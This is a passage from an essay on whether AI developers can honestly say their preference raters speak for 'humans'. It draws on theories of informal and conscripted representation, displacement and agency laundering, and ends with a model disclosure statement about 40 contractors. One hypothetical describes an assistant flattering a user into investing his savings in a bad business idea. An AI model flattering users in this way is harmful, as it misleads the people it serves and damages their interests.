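Most of this power belongs to insiders, funders and customers. A developer that claimed to represent everyone its model affects would therefore fail Montanaro's test of authorization and do poorly on accountability. It would do better if it claimed to speak only for its subscribers, because the people it claimed to represent could then cancel their subscriptions, as long as it told them enough about its raters to judge the claim.

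Jennifer Rubenstein argued in a 2014 article that it is beside the point that no one elected Oxfam, because critics should object to misuse of power rather than bad representation. The same may be true of AI companies. A developer that deleted every mention of "human preferences" from its publications would have just as much control over what its model told millions of people. This is a strong objection to judging developers mainly as representatives. But claiming to represent people is one way to justify power over them, so critics who care mostly about power still have a reason to examine the claim.

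### Raters who never volunteered

Oxfam chose to speak for the poor, but people can also become representatives without trying to. *Speaking for Others* (Salkin 2024) describes a neighbor who complains at a city council meeting on her own behalf. The council members treat her complaints as those of the whole neighborhood, which makes her its representative. Salkin calls people informal political representatives when an audience treats them as speaking or acting for others on matters suited to broad public discussion, although no systematic procedure selected them. She calls them conscripted if they don't know about the role or don't want it.

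Raters resemble this neighbor more than they resemble Oxfam. A summary of Salkin's *Speaking for Others* lists four ways an audience can make someone a representative: attribute the person's statements or actions to a group, treat the person as a credible source about the group, rely on the person's testimony about what the group wants, or invite the person to stand in for it. A developer that watches 40 contractors choose between answers and then reports what "humans" prefer attributes the contractors' choices to humans. Salkin doesn't require the developer to think of the contractors as representatives, or the contractors to agree, as Rehfeld does. But the contractors would be representatives only for that developer and in that context.

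The audience does have to be sincere, as Salkin explains in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*. During the Montgomery bus boycott, the mayor wanted to avoid negotiating with Martin Luther King Jr., so in January 1956 he met three little-known Black ministers who didn't belong to King's organization and announced that he had reached a settlement. Salkin thinks the mayor was only pretending that the ministers represented Black residents, so that others would believe it. A developer that knows its contractors speak for nobody else, but writes "humans" to impress the public, would be doing something similar. This doesn't apply to a researcher who uses a stock phrase out of habit, without meaning to deceive anyone.

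If some raters are conscripted representatives, they may have duties to the people they represent. Salkin bases these duties on a representative's power to influence how an audience sees the group, not on whether she agreed to the role. One rater usually has very little of this power. In a team of 40 doing equal work, each would make 2.5% of the choices, and the developer would seldom know her reasons for them. Salkin holds that representatives with little influence have weak duties, if any, and that those who don't know about their role are usually not to blame for neglecting it. They can also refuse duties that would burden them unduly, so a rater would not have to consult her compatriots before choosing the better of two poems.

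There may be exceptions. Suppose a developer has only one rater who speaks a certain language, and relies on her to say which words are slurs in it. She has real influence over how the developer sees the other speakers. If she realizes this, she may have a duty to say that she is giving only her own opinion and to suggest other people to ask. Salkin would excuse her from even this duty if the developer had picked her on the demeaning assumption that all speakers of the language think alike, unless the other speakers badly needed her to speak up.

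Salkin also gives the audience duties. Before treating a person as speaking for a group, the audience should have reason to believe that she knows enough, that she is willing, and that the group has authorized her or would. Sometimes it must also overcome a presumption against treating her this way, for instance when members of a dominant group tend to assume that any member of a minority can speak for the rest. Salkin admits that these conditions are difficult to meet. OpenAI asked InstructGPT applicants which cultural groups they knew, which was better than assuming that a Filipino applicant could answer for Filipinos. This gave the company some evidence of knowledge and willingness, but no evidence that any group would have authorized the applicant.

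A group's authorization affects what a representative can do for it. In 1895 Booker T. Washington told an audience of Black and white southerners in Atlanta that agitating for social equality was "the extremest folly", and promised white southerners the patient help of Black Americans. Salkin treats him as an informal representative, but argues that only a representative with the group's authorization can make concessions on its behalf. By that standard, raters can't withdraw other people's objections. If raters choose a secular answer about grief, a developer may learn something about what people like, but religious users haven't conceded that a model should answer them that way.

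The developer may itself become a representative. If officials ask a company what people want from AI and believe its answer, they are treating the company as speaking for people. Unlike most raters, the company would know this, probably welcome it and might profit from it, so it would have few of the excuses that Salkin allows to conscripts. In *Democracy within, justice without*, Salkin calls informal representation a potential "political lifeline" for oppressed and marginalized groups, and argues that those who represent them must consult them, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent. Humanity isn't a marginalized group, but it includes many, and a company that speaks about what "humans" want speaks about all of them. On Salkin's account, then, the duties fall almost entirely on the developer.

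### When a claim replaces the people it describes

The developer may also do harm by making the claim, because claiming to speak for people can silence them, as Saward warns. Suppose a product team wonders whether users mind being lectured about their diets. It already has a score labeled "human preference", which suggests that people have already been consulted. If the label were "contractors' choices from last spring", someone on the team would be more likely to propose asking the users.

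Salkin lists displacement, misdescription and failure to consult among the complaints people can make about their representatives. Displacement and misdescription are different complaints, because a reward model could predict users' choices very accurately and still displace the users if the company stopped asking them anything. Users would then have no way to raise a subject the company hadn't thought of.

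A developer might reply that it can't have silenced people who had no say to begin with. Without raters, its engineers would have made all the decisions, and 40 contractors bring in at least some outside opinion. This is a fair point about a company's first use of human feedback, but it is less convincing for a company that could afford to consult the public and thinks it already has.

The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. PRISM and Community Alignment asked thousands more people for their preferences even though plenty of earlier preference data existed. But the trend toward "alignment without humans" that Smart and colleagues describe gives Saward's worry some support, though a wish to save money would explain the trend just as well as the wording does.

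### Who gets the blame

Coyne warns that a company can also do harm by seeming to share responsibility with raters whose standards it controls. He uses the term misattribution for a mismatch between a company's public account of its training and its practice, and likens the result to what the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call "agency laundering".

Suppose an assistant flatters its users, and one of them puts his savings into a terrible business idea that it praised. The company says the model learned to flatter from human feedback. This could be true, since raters may well have preferred the flattering answers. But the company wrote the instructions, chose the raters and decided how strongly their choices would affect the model. Someone who hears only "human feedback" may conclude that people have a weakness for flattery and that the company could do little about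 it.

Responsibility can sometimes really be shared. Coyne accepts that a company had some grounds for not interfering if it really did leave a decision to independent experts or a representative body. But he also sees a case for keeping responsibility with developers, because otherwise there may be nobody to hold responsible when something goes wrong. He therefore sees an advantage in having raters simply extend the developer's judgment, since the developer then remains fully answerable.

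The company benefits if the public blames nobody for its product, as people may when an employer says that "the market" set their wages. It doesn't need them to blame its anonymous contractors, which may seem unlikely. InstructGPT's researchers left little doubt about who had set the standard, because they wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

### What a developer could do

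A developer that wants to keep the claim could try to get people outside the company to accept it. This would be more manageable if the developer followed Coyne's advice to divide the raters' work into separate questions and handle each in the way that suits it. The company could decide the assistant's tone itself, ask people with medical knowledge about doses, and seek a binding public decision only on political controversies. This would require more computing, and somebody would still have to decide what to do when the answers conflicted. The company would also have to follow public decisions it disliked.

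Setting up a panel for this purpose might not be enough. Saward cites Sarah Maddison's account of a series of elected national bodies for Aboriginal Australians, which failed partly because the government had created and funded them and partly because they had too little connection to Aboriginal communities and organizations. A panel that a developer founded, paid for and could dissolve would have the same problem, however well the developer chose its members. The panel might do better if outside organizations, such as trade unions and patients' groups, selected some of its members.

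The developer could much more easily give up the claim and describe the raters. It could say how many there were, where they lived, how it chose them and what it told them to do. It needn't publish their names, since publishing them could expose the raters to harassment.

Suppose a company plans to announce, "Humans prefer our new model's answers." It has tested the model on 40 contractors, each of whom compared 50 pairs of answers, and they chose the new model's answer in 1,240 of the 2,000 comparisons. An exact statement might read:

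> Forty contractors in the Philippines, Bangladesh and the United States compared answers from our new and old models, following instructions we have published. They chose the new model's answer 62% of the time. Twenty-five of them chose the new model's answer more often than the old model's, and the other fifteen did the reverse. We hired them partly because they tended to agree with our researchers.

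The number of contractors on each side matters because the same 62% could have come from very different results. Every contractor might have chosen the new model's answer 31 times out of 50. Or 25 of them might have chosen it 40 times each and the other 15 only 16 times each, which gives the same total of 1,240. In the second case, more than a third of the contractors usually preferred the old model, but readers couldn't tell that from the phrase "humans prefer".

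If the company uses the exact statement, it no longer predicts what anyone else will like, so to reassure a buyer in Nairobi it will have to test the model with people there. It also can't suggest that humanity has endorsed the model's values, because few readers would think that 40 contractors had settled how a model should discuss abortion. It has to admit that its own instructions and hiring affected the result, which makes it harder to blame human nature if the model turns out badly. The exact statement is far too long for a headline, but the company could write "Our contractors preferred the new model's answers" there, which is only one word longer than the original.
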